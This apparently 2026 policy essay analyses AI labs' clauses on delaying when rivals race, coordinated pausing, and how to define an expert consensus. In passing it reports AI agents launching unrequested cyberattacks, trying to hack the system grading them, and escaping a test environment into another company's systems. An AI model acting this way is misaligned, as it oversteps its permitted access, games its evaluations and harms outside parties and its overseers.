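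It would be very hard to hold OpenAI to this promise. Somebody has to estimate the other project's chance of success, and even the people running that project might disagree about it. Somebody also has to decide whether the project is value-aligned, and the Charter contains no test for that. The clause also applies only if the other project gets close "before we do", so it might never take effect if OpenAI thinks it is about as close to AGI as its rival, although that is when a race would be most dangerous.

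OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on an expert panel to verify OpenAI's own claim to have reached AGI, so the panel would not settle any of this.

OpenAI used to emphasize the clause. Its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause among the features meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Another of these features was a cap on shareholders' returns, which OpenAI abolished when it restructured in October 2025.

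The clause's status is now unclear. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in April without mentioning the promise to step aside. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, treated this as the end of the promise, which probably goes too far. Altman did not withdraw the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in late June. A comparison table by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the restructuring, lists the promise and the rest of the Charter as surviving the restructuring.

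Altman expects periods when OpenAI will work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That sounds more like a joint pause than stepping aside, and nobody would have to judge whether a rival is value-aligned. But it is a forecast and has no trigger. Altman also promises to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, so if OpenAI no longer considers itself bound by its 2018 promise, it ought to announce that.

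### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's clauses are more carefully drafted. Both clauses that can require a delay depend on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning that Anthropic concludes it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must hold back until it can make a strong case for safety. This is sensible, since a leader with time to spare can use it to work on safety. But the duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, when a competitor has caught up and the danger has probably grown.

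If competitors are close, Anthropic must delay only if there is strong evidence that all of them can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may resume once its own safety is as good as theirs. No clause requires a delay when a competitor is close behind and nobody can show that it is careful, which is the case that worries many people most.

This was probably the position in November 2026. Anthropic had declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models, so it could hardly deny that it might soon have a highly capable one. But Amodei had written in September that AI was starting to build the next generation of AI "across the industry", which suggests Anthropic did not have clear evidence that competitors would lack such a model in the near future.

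Amodei had also described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched unrequested cyberattacks and tried to hack the system grading their work. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. It would have been difficult to claim strong evidence that every competitor had the risk under control. So neither duty to delay seems to have applied, and Anthropic's pause in general releases on 30 November was voluntary.

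Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. The definition of "highly capable" makes this harder, because to apply the automated-research test to OpenAI, Anthropic would need to know how OpenAI does its research, how quickly its unreleased models are improving, and why.

Anthropic will not publish that kind of information about itself, as its redactions to METR's October assessment showed. OpenAI and Google have equally good reason to keep theirs secret. If all three do so, none is likely to have the strong evidence about the others that Anthropic's clause requires.

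### When one careless rival is enough

The clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works in the opposite direction, since a rival's bad behavior can relax OpenAI's duties. OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It can then lower its own in that area, provided that:

- it concludes that doing so does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm;
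- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that one company's safeguards protect the public less once a dangerous system is available elsewhere. This argument is good if the rival has published a model that anyone can download and keep, but weaker if the rival sells access over the internet and could withdraw the model a week later.

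The duty to acknowledge the change at least gives outsiders a finding to dispute, and Appendix A of Anthropic's policy has no equivalent. But the other developer's standard becomes the standard to exceed, and the clause by definition applies only when that developer is careless.

### The circular wait

Two companies, A and B, could both adopt Anthropic's clause about strong measures elsewhere before either has strong safeguards. A would have no evidence that B is safe, so A would not have to delay. B would not have to delay either, for the same reason. Both could continue this way indefinitely without breaking their commitments.

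If both companies already had strong safeguards and could prove it, the same clauses would keep those safeguards in place, because each company would have to match the other. But the clauses can't make careless companies adopt such safeguards.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each player prefers to cooperate, but only if the other does too. The payoffs in the table below are invented. A's payoff comes first, and higher is better.

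| | B delays | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best when both delay. But a company that delays alone gets nothing, while one that races gets at least 2. Let *p* be the probability that B delays. A can expect 4*p* from delaying and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing. Delaying is better only if 4*p* > *p* + 2, so *p* must be above two-thirds. If A is only 60 percent confident that B will delay, it should race, even though it would much rather they both delayed.

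Much depends on the 3, the payoff to a company that races while its rival delays. If winning the market is valuable enough to make that payoff 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each company then does better by racing whatever the other does, so evidence about the rival makes no difference. An executive who thinks a catastrophe would ruin every company is more likely to see the original game, while one who thinks the danger is small will see the prisoner's dilemma.

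A rival clause with real penalties could turn the second game back into the first. If a company breaks the clause, and the resulting lawsuits, lost staff and embarrassment reduce its payoff by 2, racing against a careful rival is worth 5 − 2 = 3 again. But the company faces these penalties only if people can tell that its rival was being careful, so the clause needs a judge they believe.

One competitor can also delay first. If A delays and B can see it, B gets 4 by delaying and 3 by racing, so B should delay too. The risk for A is that B's payoffs differ from what A assumed, in which case A would lose ground while it waited to find out.

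### The weight of "all"

The word "all" makes Anthropic's clause on strong measures much harder to trigger. If each of five relevant competitors has an independent 80 percent chance of being shown safe, the chance that all five pass is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Each would need a chance of about 87 percent for the overall chance to reach 50 percent. If four out of five were enough, the chance would rise to about 74 percent, but the company that failed might be the dangerous one.

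The chances are not actually independent. A common standard or a shared evaluator would tend to make companies pass or fail together, and if they always did, the figure would go back up to 80 percent. The clause also applies only to competitors that have a highly capable model or soon will. If there are two such competitors, the chance is 64 percent, assuming independence.

The same arithmetic makes it easy to trigger a clause that loosens safeguards when any one rival is careless. If each of five competitors independently has a 20 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one will is about 67 percent. An industry that relied on both kinds of clause would probably loosen its safeguards more readily than it tightened them.

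### Coordinated pausing

Companies could avoid the circular wait by agreeing on a shared trigger. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed such a scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and development. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. They all resume only after they have put precautions in place and reached certain safety thresholds.

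Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

| Version | Why a developer pauses | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A developer can ignore the pressure |
| Agreement | The developers have promised each other | Competitors who agree to stop work may break antitrust law |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them have agreed to pause if any model fails | Antitrust law again, and one auditor's mistake stops everyone or no one |
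| Legal duty | The law requires tests and a pause | Legislation is slow and stops at the border |

The shared auditor comes closest to a consensus trigger, though it is one organisation rather than a community of experts. It can see every developer's secrets without passing them on. It also reverses the logic of Anthropic's clause, because one developer's failure is enough to trigger a pause, and nobody has to prove first that all the rivals are safe. If five developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of failing, there is a 67 percent chance of a pause.

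That sensitivity could make it hard to win support for the scheme. The leading developer will usually be the first to build a dangerous model, and when that model fails the test, its competitors have to stop too. Some of them already suspect that safety warnings serve the leading firms, and a pause that kept the companies in their current order would do little to reassure them.

### What companies promised in 2026, and what they asked of others

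A group of AI company employees had already called for international work on pacing when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because the attacks by OpenAI's agents had shown what a badly aligned swarm might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

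Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

Pacing, as Amodei uses the term, means taking long enough to make models safe and leaving time "for third party evaluators to confirm this", not halting training. On a strong reading, a company would have to wait until the evaluators were satisfied. But Amodei did not promise to wait for them. Anthropic's unconditional promise was to give evaluators access.

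| Proposal | What companies have committed to | What Amodei asks of others | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic committed alone; OpenAI promised to match it | Governments should require the same of every frontier developer | METR staff are working inside Anthropic; OpenAI has signed up four assessors |
| Coordination among democracies | Regular meetings on safety standards, under the White House accord | Companies should agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support | Companies are cooperating on safety, and consumers have sued over it |
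| Global coordination | Nothing a company could deliver by itself | The US and its allies should seek agreement with authoritarian governments | The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |
| Legislation | Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards following its own outline | Lawmakers should adopt five principles, including speed limits | Amodei has published an early outline |

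The other companies quickly expressed support, but they were less specific about pace than about evaluators. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks to "prioritize safety", in the words of its policy chief. Sharing an evaluator or joining a working group does not commit a company to a slower release.

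Amodei wants the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver. Soon afterwards, Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that four consumers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. The Sherman Act is the main American law against agreements that restrain trade.

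The complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. The suit may well fail, but it gives every company's lawyers a reason to keep clauses about rivals vague or leave them out of public documents, even though a clause that outsiders are supposed to apply needs to be public and precise.

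#### The evaluators so far

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a six-person METR team with company equipment and desks at Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can still require some redactions.

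In return, METR got one useful concession for its autumn assessments. It could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. A competitor reading METR's conclusion therefore knows roughly how much of the evidence it has to take on trust. That is better than a statement from Anthropic. METR also showed some independence by finding it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

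A rival clause can work only if competitors have evidence about each other. Going by Zvi Mowshowitz's description of their terms, OpenAI's assessors have less access than METR has at Anthropic, so Anthropic's competitors may soon have better evidence about Anthropic than it has about them.

#### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of its money by selling chips to firms like the other five. The accord calls for four layers of control:

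- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

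The accord has an advantage over a rival clause because the companies signed it together and none of their duties depends on what another signatory does, so nobody has to wait. But the duties are about controls, and the accord doesn't limit the pace of development. The outside auditor reports to the company's own board, so a competitor may never see the result. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirement.

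As Basu reported, Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. People at rival companies who were deciding whether to trust OpenAI probably learned more from that report than from OpenAI's signing of the accord.

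#### Going first

In his November essay, Amodei argued that legislation should require risk assessments, tests, audits and embedded evaluators. He said it should also pace frontier development and set speed limits, so that AI does not entirely take over the work of improving itself. Such a law would solve the problem of American companies waiting for one another to act, because it would bind them all at once.

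Until then he relies on what he calls a race to the top, in which one company adopts a good practice and the others copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few recruits.

This is an executive's account of his own strategy. It fits quite well with OpenAI's quick promise on evaluators, but less well with Anthropic's reason for dropping the pause commitment, which was that others might not follow. The most likely explanation is that rivals will copy a practice if it is easy to adopt and helps with recruitment, and a long delay meets neither condition.

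### China and the limits of domestic pacing

A common objection to slowing down is that it would help China catch up. The effect depends on the size of the American lead. If American companies are eight months ahead and then spend a year working at half speed, they make six months' progress while their Chinese competitors make twelve, and the lead shrinks to two months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is more than an eight-month lead would allow.

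Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. He proposes keeping export controls, which should slow Chinese developers, while the US seeks cooperation with China on safety. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would also slow to the extent that they rely on copying American advances. It is hard to know how much they do, and a plan that needs both export controls and this reliance to have large effects is risky.

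Other critics think that domestic pacing is too weak. Amodei himself expects progress to "still seem fast". A year's delay would not much reassure anyone who thinks nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system. The Future of Life Institute's statement therefore calls for a ban on building one until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely.

Both objections could be right. There may be no pace that is slow enough for the safety research and fast enough to keep the lead. Slowing down enough without losing the lead would then require an agreement with China, which no company can deliver. Anthropic's clause has the same weakness, because "all competitors" includes foreign ones. A single Chinese developer at the frontier that keeps its safeguards secret could prevent the clause from ever applying.

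### Could outsiders judge the rivals?

In its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties ultimately decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems, and which arguments are good enough. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies might do this on a voluntary basis in the meantime. Under Appendix A of the same policy, however, Anthropic assesses its competitors itself.

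Anthropic has a stake in how it judges its competitors, because finding even one of them careless frees it from the duty to match the others and delay. A panel of outside experts would have no such stake. It could also examine confidential evidence that the companies would never show each other, and it would save work, since six companies judging one another need 30 assessments and a shared panel needs six.

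Trust would also save developers money on security, because under Anthropic's recommendations, members of a credible safety regime would not have to guard their model weights against one another.

A panel would do better to judge one model at a time, and put an expiry date on its findings, than to judge whether a company is trustworthy. Experts with good access can judge whether a company has a convincing safety case for a particular model, but whether it will keep its promises next year is a question about management, money and law, and the answer can change quickly. For example, a panel that approved Anthropic in March 2026 based on its safety policy would have relied on a document that Anthropic then amended four times by mid-July.

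The panel also needs access to every competitor. If one refuses, the experts cannot find that all are safe, and the others have no duty to delay. The drafters could exclude any company that refuses, but few boards would agree to slow down while an unexamined rival carried on.

Published safety ratings give some idea of what experts can do without inside access. In July 2025, an outside panel of experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for existential safety planning. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated companies' risk management in the same month and also put Anthropic first, with 35 percent. But the institute's panel placed Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead.

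These ratings largely measure what companies disclose, such as their safety frameworks, testing and arrangements for whistleblowers. A company gets little credit for excellent security that it keeps secret, but it can get credit for a well-written policy even though it can amend that policy. The ratings do not establish whether the risk from a particular model is contained, which Anthropic's clause requires.

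Anyone can see from public evidence that a company has no safety framework or has released a model without publishing any tests, but confirming that good controls work takes inside access. Public evidence is therefore more useful to a company that wants to loosen its safeguards because one rival is careless than to anyone trying to show that all the rivals are careful.

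## Who counts as the expert community

A company that promises to act once "most independent biosecurity experts" agree has to decide who those experts are. American courts have faced a similar problem for a century. A judge who lets a jury hear about a new scientific method needs some assurance that it works. For seventy years, judges usually asked whether the relevant scientists accepted the method.

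### A lie detector and its field

In 1923, James Frye appealed against his murder conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury hear about a lie detector test that supported his story. The psychologist William Moulton Marston had devised the test, which tracked a suspect's systolic blood pressure during questioning. The historian Jill Lepore used Marston's family papers to reconstruct the case in *Proving Frye as a Matter of Law, Science, and History*.

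The appeals court in *Frye v. United States* held that the principle behind expert testimony must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The court upheld the conviction because Marston's test had not yet gained that acceptance among "physiological and psychological authorities".

The court did not explain why it chose those two fields, although the choice may well have decided the case. Very few people worked on detecting lies in 1923, and most of them presumably thought it could be done. If the court had treated deception testing as a separate field, Marston's test might have counted as generally accepted.

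For decades, American courts admitted bite-mark comparison largely on the testimony of forensic dentists, who practised the method and believed in it. In 2016, a council of scientists advising President Obama judged it by general scientific standards and concluded that it fell far short of them.

An expert community tends to consist of people who believe in the field's methods if it is defined narrowly, and of people who have never used them if it is defined broadly. Forensic Science Simplified's *The Frye Standard* describes the test in practice as acceptance by "a meaningful proportion of the relevant scientific community", which doesn't specify how large the proportion must be or who belongs to the community.

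An AI company would face the same choice. People who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers, so a poll of them will probably find more alarm than a poll of everyone who publishes on machine learning. Neither group is a neutral choice, and a company that drafts its own trigger can pick the group it expects to give the answer it wants.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made general acceptance just one of four factors for federal judges to weigh, along with whether scientists can test the method, how often it errs, and whether it has been peer reviewed. No single factor is necessary or sufficient, so a judge can admit a good method before the field accepts it, or exclude a bad one that all its practitioners accept.

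This is probably the better rule for courts, but it is hard to copy in an AI policy. Nobody knows the error rate of a test for dangerous capabilities, because nobody can run the real experiment to check it. The factors also have to be weighed by someone. In court that is a judge with no stake in the result, but under a company policy it would usually be an executive, so the trigger would no longer depend on outside agreement.

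### Goldman's five tests

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He discusses five kinds of evidence, some of which are easier to use on AI than others:

- The experts' arguments. Outsiders often can't check the premises, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. A company and its critics can both do this if the experts publish their reasoning.
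- Agreement from other experts. Anyone can count heads, though the count may mislead.
- Appraisals by third parties, including degrees and professional qualifications. A company could easily require a doctorate in virology. Evaluating AI models has no comparable qualification.
- Interests and biases. Critics can apply this test at least as well as the company, since they have more reason to look.
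- Track records. Both sides can use these where experts have made predictions that came true or failed.

Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence of expertise. Only an astronomer can work out the date of an eclipse years ahead, but anyone can see on the day whether the astronomer was right. The public can check predictions about what AI models will be able to do next year in much the same way, but by the time it can check a warning of catastrophe, it is too late to act on it.

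Even where forecasting records exist, they do not always help identify the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022. Some were specialists in AI, pandemics and other risks, while others were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on past questions. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

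Bias is easy to spot when one expert has a stake and the other does not. Goldman cites research on cancer drugs in which 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. He considers a bias shared by a whole field more serious, because consulting more of its members only exposes a layperson to the same bias. AI safety researchers accuse the industry of having a shared bias, and are accused of the same by sceptics.

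#### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman's most useful argument for anyone drafting a consensus trigger is about counting experts. Suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe that a model is dangerous. A layperson who already knows X's view should ask how much Y's view adds, which depends on this ratio:

P(Y agrees with X, if the model is dangerous) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if it is safe)

If Y repeats whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y follows X only half the time, as long as Y is no more likely to follow X when X is right than when X is wrong.

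Three experts' warnings are stronger evidence of danger if the experts reached their opinions independently. Suppose each expert would call a dangerous model dangerous 80 percent of the time and would wrongly call a safe one dangerous 20 percent of the time. One warning then multiplies the odds of danger by four, and three independent warnings multiply them by 64. A layperson who starts at even odds should put the probability of danger at 80 percent after one warning and above 98 percent after three. But if all three experts took their opinion from the same report, the probability should stay at 80 percent.

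A minority of experts can outweigh a majority that relies on a single source. If ten researchers rely on one report that a model is dangerous, and two others independently conclude that it is safe, a layperson should put the chance of danger at 20 percent.

This is a serious problem for AI because few people see unreleased models, and everyone else reads what those few write. Goldman allows that a reader adds something by looking for flaws in the argument and finding none. Anthropic made this much harder for readers when it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in October. A hundred professors who found METR's summary convincing would have added little to METR's own judgment.

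### Five candidate groups

| Group | What its members know best | Access to unreleased models | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | How models learn and where they fail | None, unless they work for the developer | Good for many academics, poor for industry researchers |
| Hazard specialists, such as virologists and security engineers | What an attacker needs and where attacks usually fail | Only if a company invites them | Usually good |
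| Professional evaluators | How to test models, and how tests mislead | Some, on the company's terms | Fair, though they need the company to let them back in |
| Forecasters | How to turn mixed evidence into a probability | None | Good |
| Company staff | The model itself | Full | Poor |

Groups with better access are less independent. Company staff have the most access, but their pay, and often the value of their shares, depends on the product. Evaluators have less access than staff but are more independent. Forecasters have little to gain from any particular answer, but they have to rely on what the other groups publish.

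No single group of experts can fully answer a question like the one about novices and pathogens. A virologist knows which laboratory steps beginners fail at, but may not know whether a better prompt would get more help out of the model. An evaluator is likely to understand prompting but not the laboratory work. It would make sense for virologists to decide what sort of help would matter and for evaluators to decide whether the model gives it. Company staff could supply evidence to both groups without having a vote.

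Outsiders occasionally have better evidence than the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. During those days, Hugging Face's security engineers knew the most about what the models could do.

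Nolan also reports that several outside safety experts thought the incident might have crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this. Its current policy did not require it to consider those experts' views, but a consensus trigger would have required someone to decide whether they represented most of the expert community or only the few people a reporter had called.

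AI models are now a possible sixth group. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. He lists several remaining challenges, including conditional questions, which are about how one event would change the chance of another. Safety triggers often depend on the answer to a conditional question, such as how much releasing a model would raise the risk of an attack.

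The Forecasting Research Institute runs a dashboard on which several leading language models estimate the risk of catastrophe. These models are fast and cheap, but the companies that train them would have duties that depend on their forecasts. Models trained on much the same text are also unlikely to be independent of one another in Goldman's sense.

### How much the answers differ

Surveys give some idea of how much the choice of group changes the result. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, polled researchers who had published at leading AI venues; it defends its methods in an *FAQ*. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London, reports a poll of people who had posted AI papers online. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard.

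The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public. Its estimates in the table come from the May and June 2026 survey, as the institute summarised them in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

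| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered this question | Chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard event | People who came to a talk on AI risk | Nearly the same question, before the talk | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
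| O'Donovan and colleagues, mid-2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | The panel's experts | Chance of an AI-related catastrophe | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |

The Harvard audience's median was roughly ten times the researchers'. A small change in wording and more than two years of progress in AI may explain some of the difference. But people who spend an evening hearing about AI risk are probably more worried than average, which is likely the main reason.

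The wording of a survey question matters at least as much as the choice of people who answer it. O'Donovan and colleagues' 3 percent is compatible with the AI Impacts result, although they present it as a corrective to the focus on extinction and criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they could predict the future. A researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction can still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about "alignment and control" separately, at 4 percent, and some of those people may have had the same disasters in mind.

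The institute's panel shows how the wording of a question can affect the answers of a single group. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and superforecasters in the survey that produced the 2 percent figure also thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. A company could cite either answer as what the experts believe.

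#### Who doesn't answer

O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3 percent finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses, from 4.3 percent of those invited. AI Impacts got responses from a larger share, about 14 percent of the roughly 20,000 researchers it approached.

Some people who don't respond object to the survey itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to take part because he thought they took the "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts replies that 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and that four versions of its extinction question got similar answers. This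 is a good defence against the charge that pessimists were more likely to finish, but it doesn't show how people who never started, like Dietterich, would have answered.

METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. A survey this small can show where people disagree and why, but if one of the eight experts changes their mind, the share of experts holding a view moves by 12.5 percentage points.

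None of these surveys singled out virologists, who would matter most for the pathogen question. The Council on Foreign Relations polled 350 foreign policy experts in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. Almost all agreed that governments are failing to keep up with AI, but they disagreed about most of what would follow by 2035.

#### Insiders, and old answers

People inside the companies tend to expect more from AI, both good and bad. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts its experts' 2 percent estimate with the 25 percent chance of extinction Amodei has given. In a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. Many company employees think automated AI research may be close. They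 have seen more evidence than most academics, but they also chose to work at these companies, often because they already believed in the technology.

Expert opinion also changes quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2024 survey, only 9 percent thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The two surveys asked different questions, but a company that relied on the older one to describe the field today would risk describing it wrongly.

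News reports can blur the results further. In July, International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) described a study whose respondents saw a 20 percent chance that AI would do something "catastrophic" within five years. According to the headline, one in five scientists thought AI could develop dangerous capabilities, which is a different finding. An average of 20 percent could mean that every expert sees a 20 percent chance, in which case they agree, or that a fifth of them are certain and the rest see no danger at all, in which case they are deeply divided.

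### Can a standing body speak for the experts?

A company could avoid polling anyone by adopting the findings of an existing scientific body. Two international bodies might seem suitable.

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February, with help from more than 100 experts. Its advisory panel includes nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The countries include China but not the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

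The report is a careful summary of the research by well-qualified people, but nobody has formally agreed to it, even though it looks like a world consensus. The panel gives "technical feedback only", and the writers have full discretion over the text. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for it. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, the governments or even Bengio.

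The report also makes no policy recommendations and relies mostly on evidence that others have produced. On biological weapons, for example, it notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would give novices meaningful help. A company whose trigger required the report to confirm this would have been waiting for it to repeat the companies' own findings. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as independent critics of the industry. The senior advisers included Dietterich, who had refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey.

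The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal membership. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) provides for 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

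These rules make it hard for one country or company to dominate the panel, but they are not designed to find the 40 people who know most about frontier models. Americans can hold at most 5 percent of the seats, although American companies build most of those models. This limit is reasonable for a body that advises the whole world on AI in schools, hospitals and workplaces, but nationality is a poor guide to who knows what one company's model can do in a laboratory.

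The balance did not satisfy everyone, either. The Secretary-General chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies reviewed them, and the Inquirer reported that the American delegate called the process "nontransparent". According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the Assembly approved the list in February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Ukraine abstained and raised a possible conflict of interest because the Russian nominee helped manage a large state-owned bank. Britain asked the members to publish rules for handling their disagreements. Any panel that had to make determinations would need such rules from the start.

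The panel's mandate would keep it from acting as a judge in any case. It covers only non-military AI, and its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027. The UN (2026) acknowledged that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. The EU's scientific panel is better suited to a trigger because it can send formal alerts to a regulator.

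By Goldman's reasoning, requiring both bodies to agree would strengthen a company's trigger less than it appears to. Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, and both mainly review existing research.

### What the employees' letter shows

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by employees of frontier developers, has a better claim to represent the people who see unreleased models. Its signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Tyler Johnston, head of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that such "strong consensus" among bitter rivals was a warning that deserved attention.

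The signatories chose themselves, however, so the letter shows only the minimum level of support. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count from the first day:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,300 |

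The 96 percent who did not sign may have agreed, disagreed or been unavailable. Many of them work in sales or administration, so support among researchers was probably higher than 4 percent. Mowshowitz thinks far more than 4 percent of the best-known people signed.

Management probably explains some of the differences between companies. Anthropic endorsed the letter and its chief executive signed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Employees need less courage to sign a letter their boss supports than one their boss opposes, and outsiders learn less from it about what those employees think. But most of these signatories would lose money if AI development slowed down, which makes their warning more credible than the same words from a rival industry.

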